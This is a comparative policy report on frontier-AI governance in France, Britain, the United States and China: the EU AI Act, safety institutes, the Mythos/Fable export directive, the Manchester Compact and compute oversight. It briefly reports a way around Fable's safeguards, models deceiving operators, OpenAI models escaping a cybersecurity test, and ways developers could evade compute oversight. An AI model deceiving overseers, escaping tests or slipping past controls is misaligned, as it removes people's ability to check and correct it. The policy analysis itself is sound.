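The strictest rules on frontier models in France come from the EU's AI Act, which has imposed legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies may show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

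Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. French ministers cannot use these powers, even over Mistral. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI, and the Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

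This helps explain why INESIA concentrates on national security, where France keeps its own authority. ANSSI says the institute's work also supports the application of the AI Act. France, in turn, influences EU policy. French officials tried to soften the duties on general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations, and the Cour des comptes gave France some credit for the faster pace of European AI policy in 2025.

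These rules apply in the same way in Ireland and the Netherlands, so a French developer's duty to assess loss of control is not evidence of the planning tradition of Monnet and Massé. France's own part is applying European law, which it has sometimes done slowly. Loupia reports that in October 2026, almost two years after the European deadline, cybersecurity duties for French companies still depended on a bill that the Assemblée nationale had not debated in full session.

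### What the planners wrote about

The official remit of the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (HCSP), France's state planning body, covers technology as well as demographic, economic, social, environmental, health and cultural questions.

The high commission's largest recent project, "France 2035, France 2050", is the nearest thing France now has to Massé's study looking ahead to 1985. Over ten months, more than a hundred people worked on ten chapters, on subjects from the economy to defence and democracy. The high commissioner, Clément Beaune, previewed the findings in July 2026. In *La loi des grandes options*, Beaune (2026) picked out an ageing population, attitudes to risk, divisions between regions and strategic dependence. The project may well discuss dangerous AI, but Beaune did not present it as one of the main things the country should prepare for.

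Beaune's essay mentions AI once, in a list of much-discussed changes that also includes the ecological transition, ageing, rearmament and threats to democracy. He opens with an opinion poll in which 73 per cent of French people expected the present pension system to have disappeared by 2050, and 64 per cent said the same of social security in its current form. He wrote that they imagined "not a catastrophe, but a silent erosion" of what holds them together. Two weeks later the HCSP published the project's first note, on public finances. Its press release, *« France 2035, France 2050 » Focus Finances publiques* (2026), listed demography, ecology, defence and economic change as the growing pressures on French society.

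Subjects such as pensions suit a planning office. Most of the people who will draw a French pension in 2050 are already working, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well, and the finance ministry can calculate the cost. A dangerous AI model might appear within two years, and nobody can forecast its effects with similar confidence. Massé built his method for this kind of uncertainty, but his successors have mostly used it for more predictable subjects.

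Beaune wants to give planning back some of its force. He proposes that parliament debate and pass a five-year law at the start of each presidential term, setting out the country's priorities and what it will give up. A 1982 law already allows this. Trade unions, companies, experts and elected officials would prepare the choices together, as they did under the old Plan. Multi-year spending limits based on the law would bind the annual budgets, which would require amending the constitution. Each minister would receive four or five goals, and parliament would review public indicators of progress every year.

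A law like this could make AI safety harder to neglect. If parliament chose it as a priority, a minister would have to answer for it and the government could not quietly drop it from the budget. But the law might also work against AI safety, because a government limited to a few priorities must leave most things out. Beaune's examples are energy and climate, innovation, defence, demographic change and regional development. AI would most naturally come under innovation, where the usual measure of success is growth.

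Beaune complains that France has lost its overall strategy by producing too many separate ones. AI policy is a good example, with its three phases, separate commission, complex governance and summits. The presidency has also kept adding expert groups. In November 2026 the Élysée published the work of a commission on generative AI and human vulnerability, whose members included psychiatrists, lawyers and a neuropsychologist. They studied emotional attachment to chatbots, the loss of independent judgement, and risks to children. Senators questioned the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, about the government's strategy that month, and Molierac (2026) covered the session under the headline *Souveraineté et emplois* ("Sovereignty and jobs").

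The AI work of the HCSP and its predecessors continues the old Plan's interest in employment, industry and living standards. This suggests that the planning tradition did not give French officials a habit of looking for distant dangers, since such a habit should be easiest to find in these bodies. The tradition has probably survived better in France's multi-year spending programmes with national priorities, and in the belief that the state should help to create an industry. Neither leads naturally to studying catastrophic risk.

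On 3 December 2026 Macron launched another planning exercise, "France 2050", to follow the France 2030 investment programme. Boursorama's *Macron lance une réflexion sur France 2050 et critique la campagne* (2026) reports that he accused the candidates to succeed him of paying too little attention to the future. According to 24matins' *Macron lance France 2050 et s'invite dans la campagne présidentielle* (2026), a committee will report in March 2027. That is about two months before he leaves office, so the next president will decide whether to use its work.

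## What have the United States and Britain done about the same risks?

Britain and the United States both announced public bodies to test advanced AI models in November 2023, before France or China had an equivalent. This counts against the claim that market-led governments give less attention to long-term risks. The British body has studied the risk of people losing control of AI from the start. The American one now concentrates on more immediate risks, and in 2026 the US government began restricting particular models on national security grounds.

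### Britain's early start

In September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the British government published its National AI Strategy, which it called a ten-year plan. In it, the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a very capable system whose goals differ from those of the people who built it. The promise is weak evidence of foresight because it was one sentence in a long document, and the strategy assigned no staff to it.

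In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its purpose was at first partly industrial, since ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in the technology. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By the time of the Bletchley summit in November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

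The institute's founding paper gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test models, do research and share information with other governments. The paper listed loss of control among the subjects for testing, along with cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and harm to society. The institute isn't a regulator, so it relies on companies to let it examine their models.

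For the same summit, the Government Office for Science described five scenarios for the world in 2030. In one, capable but unpredictable AI causes serious harm through accidents and misuse, while in another, AI falls short of expectations. Massé's study group had used much the same method to imagine France in 1985, but the British office used it without a planning commission.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. It kept working on loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. By then it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That annual budget is more than five times the total cost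 of Inria's research programme on AI evaluation in France.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart models, documents, non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from this work.

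### A risk without a score

AI has been less prominent in Britain's general emergency planning. Since 2008 the government has published the National Risk Register, which lists the disasters that public bodies and companies should prepare for. For each acute risk, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario and score its likelihood and impact. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for attacks, so the register's horizon is no longer than that of a Chinese five-year plan.

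The 2023 edition treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem like climate change or antibiotic resistance. It gave chronic risks no scores or worst-case scenarios. The short entry on AI acknowledged that the technology's effects were uncertain, then described current policies, including the coming summit. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate publication.

An emergency planner could do little with that entry. The register described a pandemic that hospitals and councils could rehearse for, but not an AI accident. Chinese planners left much the same gap when they promised an emergency response without saying what kind of emergency they meant. In Britain, a specialist institute was looking ahead to the risk of losing control of AI, but its work had not reached the register, which other public bodies use to prepare.

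### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham raised the subject with the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he reads from a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

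The institute also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

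- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these is about loss of control. None yet has a threshold at which a developer must stop, though the institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His government has put off a domestic AI bill, so for now he can only ask companies to cooperate.

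The government's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The Prime Minister's Office does not give the institute's share, so readers can tell little from these figures about spending on loss of control.

Events also had some influence. The week before, hackers had attacked the work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. But the cyberattack alone does not explain why he warned about AI that improves itself. That part of his warning closely follows the institute's letter, which is good evidence that a small technical body can bring a distant danger to the attention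 of a head of government.

### The American plan and the testing centre

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The Trump administration repealed its predecessor's main AI order in January 2025 but kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, a standard that is hard to meet today for a loss of control that would only become possible with a future model.

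In July 2025 the US administration published its national AI strategy. The administration wanted private companies to lead innovation, and described the strategy's goals as being for "near-term execution", a phrase quoted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It also promised to watch for unforeseen risks.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military. The stated reason is that armed forces can't easily use a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

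Another passage calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, praised it for recognising that powerful systems might create new dangers "in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and other weapons. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticised the plan for leaving out systems more capable than people, which would be even harder to understand. China's five-year plan has a similar gap.

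CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri found that the United States has no standing capacity to identify emerging strategic technologies and judge how it compares with its rivals. Intelligence agencies assess developments abroad, the Commerce Department assesses those at home, and officials rarely combine the results. A planning office might correct this weakness.

CAISI has regular access to new models. TokenFeed, an AI news site, reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The companies supply versions with weaker safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The testing takes place in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic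 and OpenAI did not require any public account of the results.

### June 2026

American policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. At first, the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems.

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI models on 21 May but withdrew it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web reports that the draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June without the usual ceremony.

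That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, then uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

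The order covers a model only if it is good at hacking. It would not cover a model just because it could help someone make a pathogen or had deceived its operators. The order gives NIST a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. It provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for some of the work.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory export-control directive barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company cut off every customer.

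The letter gave no details of the government's concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that the American government and Britain's institute had both helped to test the safeguards before release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

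On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, while Anthropic worked with officials to widen access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and "not a win for security".

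Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had planned a general launch. It shared the partners' names with officials and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the White House's cyber and science offices had raised concerns, and officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could get the models. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

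Critics soon called this a licensing system. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. A formal licence would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal, but Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully require one without a statute. A statute already authorises export controls, which may be why officials used them.

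### What is still secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models by early August but has not published it. The AI Now Institute reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, may see it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders lack basic facts, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

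Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under freedom of information law (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the group agreed to narrow its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal basis for the arrangements. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

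The government has good reason to hide some of this, because publishing a hacking test would help developers and attackers prepare for it. That does not explain why the legal basis must be secret. A columnist at Semafor suspected that officials had little to hide because their method was still undeveloped. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so they can't tell whether the framework covers anything beyond hacking.

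### What drove each step

| Step | Immediate cause | Main decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2023 | Rapid progress in chatbots, and warnings from researchers and companies | Prime minister |
| American AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Competition with China and the military's need for reliable AI | White House |
| Order on early access, 2 June 2026 | Mythos's hacking ability | President, with the NSA choosing the models |
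| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, 12 June 2026 | A suspected way around Fable's safeguards | Commerce Department |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June 2026 | Fear of hostile governments using the models | White House cyber and science offices |
| Manchester Compact proposal, November 2026 | The institute's letter, talks with developers and a cyberattack | Prime minister |

Companies supplied much of the information behind these decisions, as Hayek would have expected. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do before the government had a policy for such models, and the British institute's warning concerned work inside AI companies. The institute also has public employees who can check what the companies tell them, a capacity that prices could not have supplied.

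The British institute owed more to foresight than the American measures of June 2026 did, since those responded to abilities that models already had. OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July, too late to have caused the measures. If the Trump administration had been planning for models like Mythos, it would probably have had a testing procedure ready in April instead of having to write one in the summer.

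Politics may also have influenced the action against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use of its models. The two sides were still in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system arbitrary. But the government also delayed GPT-5.6, whose developer had signed a contract with the Pentagon, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

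### Foresight without a planner, or planning for security?

One reading of this history is that a government can look ahead without a planning body, and Britain is good evidence for it. Britain's institute had money, staff and a brief that included loss of control more than a year before France announced INESIA. It has survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. Its early start counts against the prediction that planners would fund work on the danger first.

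Distance from the leading AI companies could explain the difference in dates as well as planning does, so the difference doesn't prove that markets make governments more far-sighted. Thurnherr (2025) observes that the British and American institutes are unusual among such bodies because both are in countries with frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, so Sunak could easily invite its head to Downing Street. China also had large AI developers in 2023, but they were further from the frontier.

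The American case also suggests that such foresight is fragile. A new administration changed the testing centre's name and brief within five months of taking office, and a year later the president gave the main decision about frontier models to the NSA. Britain's institute also depends on the goodwill of ministers, who created it without a statute.

Under the other reading, these states plan for security but leave the economy to markets. Johnson gave this reading some support by naming the Department of Defense the nearest American counterpart to Japan's industry ministry. Security officials decide which models the June order covers, and the Action Plan proposes giving the Pentagon priority access to private computing in a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in American policy from AI safety, such as making systems reflect human values, to AI security,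 such as protecting them from attack.

Security agencies have a large part in American AI policy, but what they did in June hardly amounted to planning. Within six weeks the president dropped one order and signed another, and his officials withdrew two models and then restored them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A security planner would have set the threshold first and then applied it to each model.

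The two readings also differ over which dangers a government is likely to notice. If security agencies assess the risks, they will probably notice the danger of an enemy using AI as a weapon sooner than the danger of developers failing to control it. American policy fits that pattern closely. British policy fits it less well, because the institute belongs to the technology ministry and the first guardrail of the Manchester Compact concerns control.

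However, Britain's ability to foresee risks depends partly on American decisions, because most of the models its institute needs to test come from American companies. Chatham House warns that restricting foreign access to American models also restricts foreign safety institutes, and the June directive barred all foreign nationals. If the secret framework contains a similar limit, the British institute could lose early access to the models it was set up to warn about.

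## Do planning governments centralise computing power?

China's planners decide where much of the country's AI computing goes, but they share its ownership with local governments and private companies and have only begun to influence who uses it. France, despite its planning tradition, increasingly depends on private data centres, as the United States and Britain do. None of the four governments has enforced safety rules on developers through compute that it planned itself.

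### Four meanings of "centralised"

People who call compute "centralised" may mean any of four things:

- **Ownership:** the state, or a company it controls, owns the machines.
- **Location:** the state decides where companies build data centres.
- **Use:** the state decides who may run what on the machines.
- **Safety enforcement:** the state uses its hold over the machines to enforce safety rules, for example by refusing chips to a developer that has not tested its model.

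A government can have one of these powers without the others. It may own a supercomputer and let a committee of scientists allocate its hours. Or it may own no machines and still use export bans to decide who gets chips. Control over use matters most for the claim that planners direct more compute.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China's big eastern cities have most of the customers for computing, while its western and northern regions have cheap electricity, cool air and spare land. In 2021 the NDRC, the planning ministry, announced a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to bring the two together. Early the next year the authorities approved eight national computing hubs containing ten data-centre clusters. China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022) lists four hubs in or around large urban regions such as Beijing and Shanghai, and four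 in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

The Chinese state chose Inner Mongolia as a region for data centres, and private firms have put in much of the money because electricity is cheap there and the climate is cool. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that green electricity in the region costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that data centres can use outside air for cooling nearly ten months a year. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

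The next stage is to connect the data centres, so that a company in Shanghai can rent idle chips in Gansu. In April 2026 the leadership made this computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. By September, according to Xinhua, more than 70 transmission corridors linked the main hubs and regions. A national platform had over 10,000 business users and more than 200 suppliers.

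So far the platform works mostly as a marketplace. The fifteenth five-year plan, in EUCLERA's translation, calls for "market-oriented construction and operation" of computing infrastructure. It also calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling, which means finding free machines and sending work to them. The plan's stated aim is to match supply with demand and cut costs for small firms, though a scheduler that could refuse work would control use.

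State ownership may grow. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NDRC was drafting a five-year plan worth about 2 trillion yuan, under which state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that the draft calls for a single grid by 2028 and for domestic suppliers to provide at least 80 per cent of the technology.

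Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already given the $295 billion figure in January 2025, as a projection of total investment in data infrastructure. Spread over five years, it comes to about $59 billion a year. That is less than the 2025 capital spending of either Meta ($72 billion) or Microsoft (about $110 billion), according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

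### Idle chips and a shortage of chips

Many of China's new AI data centres are underused. In 2025 they offered about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one AI chip available for an hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 37 per cent. *全国500座智算中心* ("The country's 500 AI computing centres"; 赛格大道, 2026) attributes these figures to CAICT, a state-backed research academy. The research arm of Inspur, a server maker, puts average use at about 30 per cent.

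Such estimates need care. The news site Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) ("China's computing surplus is a false problem") distinguishes at least five ways of measuring use: whether the racks contain machines, whether the machines are switched on, how hard the chips work, how much training time is lost to faults and waiting, and whether anyone pays. Guancha also rejects a widely quoted claim that up to 80 per cent of Chinese data centres may be idle, because the figure mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI.

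Meanwhile, the best machines are in full use. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly a single card in the company's cloud was idle. Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai data centre manager, told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). For instance, training needs large clusters of connected chips, which a small centre can't supply even when its chips are idle.

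Local officials had little reason to worry about whether computing centres were used. Their superiors judged them on investment, server racks and theoretical capacity, while a company running a centre needed paying customers. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI in their five-year plans, and one county in Shandong planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. As the model of competing tasks predicted, officials met their capacity targets whether or not the capacity was used.

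Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies less well, because the builders were hundreds of local governments and companies, many of them close to their local markets, rather than one distant board. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from an Australian think tank, blames speculative building and competition between governments. Private firms also joined the rush. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, counts more than 500 new data centre projects announced from late 2023 to early 2024, as companies stockpiled chips after the release of GPT-4.

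Beijing responded by taking more control over where computing capacity is located. W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* reports that the NDRC began a nationwide review, tightened scrutiny of new projects and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, reads the fifteenth plan as reasserting central authority over where capacity goes. Schaefer thinks American export controls are the main motive, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips has to make good use of the ones it has. China's cloud utilisation is about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

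The shortage also leads Chinese companies to seek computing power abroad. 赛格大道 estimates that China's leading chip foundry can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand exceeds 4.2 million. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has invested over $2.1 billion in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. The NDRC's scheduling platform covers Chinese provinces, so it largely excludes the computing power that some leading developers rent overseas.

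### France's public machines

The French state owns several important supercomputers and decides who can use them. The best known for AI is Jean Zay, near Paris, which serves researchers and some companies. The Cour des comptes found that a recent extension had raised its capacity from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations a second). Of the money for the extension, €40 million came from the national AI strategy and €5 million from the public computing agency. Demand was still more than five times what the larger machine could supply.

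A second machine, Alice Recoque, should be able to make at least a billion billion calculations a second. When the auditors reported in November 2025, France planned to build it by the end of 2026 with money from its cloud-computing strategy and from EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. The armed forces also have Asgard, a classified machine that cost €600 million and is not connected to the internet. The state has complete control over Asgard but uses it only for military work.

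For anything much larger, France is counting on private investors. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Macron's government offered them 35 sites suitable for data centres. The state electricity company EDF offered land of its own. In May, the state investment bank Bpifrance announced a campus near Paris together with the Emirati fund MGX, the American chip company Nvidia, and Mistral. The campus could eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts, more than the output of a typical nuclear reactor.

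The auditors concluded that the state would no longer be able to finance most of this infrastructure. They said French policy had until then mainly been about opening public machines to private users, but would now have to settle how researchers and other companies could use private machines that had received some public money. The European Union's planned "gigafactories", for which the auditors suggested private operators, are an example. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, half as many as Colossus, a machine belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had in March 2025.

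This differs greatly from the early Plan, which involved large public investments in industry. A government can still get a say in who uses a data centre by helping to fund it, provided ministers ask for this before they sign the contract.

### The United States and Britain

American companies own most of their country's compute and decide how to use it. The largest project of 2025, Stargate, belongs to a group led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. President Trump announced it at the White House, but the promised $500 billion was to come from investors.

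The federal government has a planned programme too. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The department picks the scientific problems and vets the users. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, yet the platform depends heavily on companies. For example, Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

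The US government has also bought stakes in chip companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Later that year it agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a small company developing lasers for chip-making. These purchases resemble the industrial policy of a plan-rational state, but they give the government little control over compute. It has no seat on Intel's board, and its shares do not let it decide what customers run on the chips.

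Britain runs its public computing power as a service for researchers. Its £225 million Isambard-AI machine in Bristol opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 3 per cent as many as xAI's Colossus had at the time. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that ministers promised in January 2025 to expand twentyfold by 2030. Ministers also accepted a proposal for a small-scale form of planning, in which programme directors would give computing time to promising national projects.

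In Britain, too, private investment exceeds public investment. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British firm Nscale announced a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, over four times as many as Isambard-AI. The government influences where data centres are built by promising faster planning permission and help with grid connections in "AI Growth Zones", the first of which was at Culham in Oxfordshire.

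### How the four compare

The scores in the table are judgements, and they cover each country's compute as a whole.

| Country | Ownership | Location | Use | Safety enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Medium: state firms, local governments and private clouds | High: national hubs and central review of projects | Low, but rising: a national platform matches users with machines | None |
| France | Low: public research and military machines | Medium: the state offers sites and power | Low: the state allocates time on its own machines | None |
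| United States | Low: national laboratories | Low: companies choose, sometimes on federal land | Low: the state allocates time on its own machines | None in force |
| Britain | Low: public research machines | Medium: growth zones | Low: the state allocates time on its own machines | None |

China stands out for where its computing power is located and, to a lesser extent, for who owns it. France scores the same as Britain on every measure, which suggests that a past planning tradition has little effect once the state has lost the money that went with it. A state with a working planning system seems to direct computing power more, but mostly by influencing where machines go.

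### Who owns the world's AI compute?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) has the best figures on public and private ownership. It collected public information on large AI systems and added up their theoretical performance. Companies' share of the total rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share belonging to governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. Most of the remainder had mixed ownership or substantial government funding. Governments kept building, but the performance of their leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for companies' machines.

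The dataset ends in March 2025 and covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers. It covers government machines better than private ones because companies publish less, so it could greatly overstate the public share. If it included half of all public capacity but only an eighth of the rest, the true public share would be about 4 per cent, not the dataset's 15.

The study's figures don't measure how much computing power the Chinese state directs, because the study counts a system as private if a company owns it. By that definition, a data centre owned by China Mobile, which the state controls, would be private.

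More recent data cover individual owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides chip sales among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and information about data centres. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total in Epoch AI's data, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. Epoch AI has no separate category for governments and puts every owner it does not track under "Other".

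China's own figures suggest it has somewhat more computing power than Epoch AI estimates. Xinhua puts the country's AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 exaflops, which would equal about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips if officials measured it at the precision commonly used for AI training. Epoch AI's estimate implies roughly one million at the end of 2025. The different dates explain some of the gap, since the official figure had nearly tripled in a year, and Epoch AI leaves out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. Xinhua does not give the precision, and the same chip can be rated much higher at a lower precision.

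Owning computing power is also different from using it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) begins to estimate how much the leading developers use.

### Easier oversight, or a faster race?

The case for overseeing AI through compute is partly that chips and data centres are physical. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, suppliers can withhold them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

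A rough calculation shows what an overseer might see. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on chips that can do 10¹⁵ a second, and keeps them at 40 per cent of that speed. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million card-hours. That would occupy 30,000 chips for more than three months. It is also about 5 per cent of all the card-hours that customers used in China's AI data centres in 2025, so a national scheduler would be unlikely to miss it. The scheduler could ask for safety tests before assigning the machines, and could stop the run if something went wrong.

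A developer could avoid notice by splitting the work among several owners, renting computing power abroad or finding a method that needs fewer operations. The overseer would also learn how large a training run was, but not how dangerous the model would be.

A government does not need to own computing power to carry out this kind of oversight. Five companies own most of the world's compute, so the American government could require them to report large training runs. A government that owns the machines may even be a worse overseer. If an agency has spent billions on half-empty data centres and its superiors judge it by how fully the centres are used, it has a reason to accept a large customer without asking many questions.

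Critics also worry that state programmes speed up the AI race. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Bloomberg describes surpassing the United States as one aim of China's data centre plan. Each government can then cite the other's programme as a reason for its own. But private companies already race one another, and a single national project might let a country slow development without one domestic developer falling behind another.

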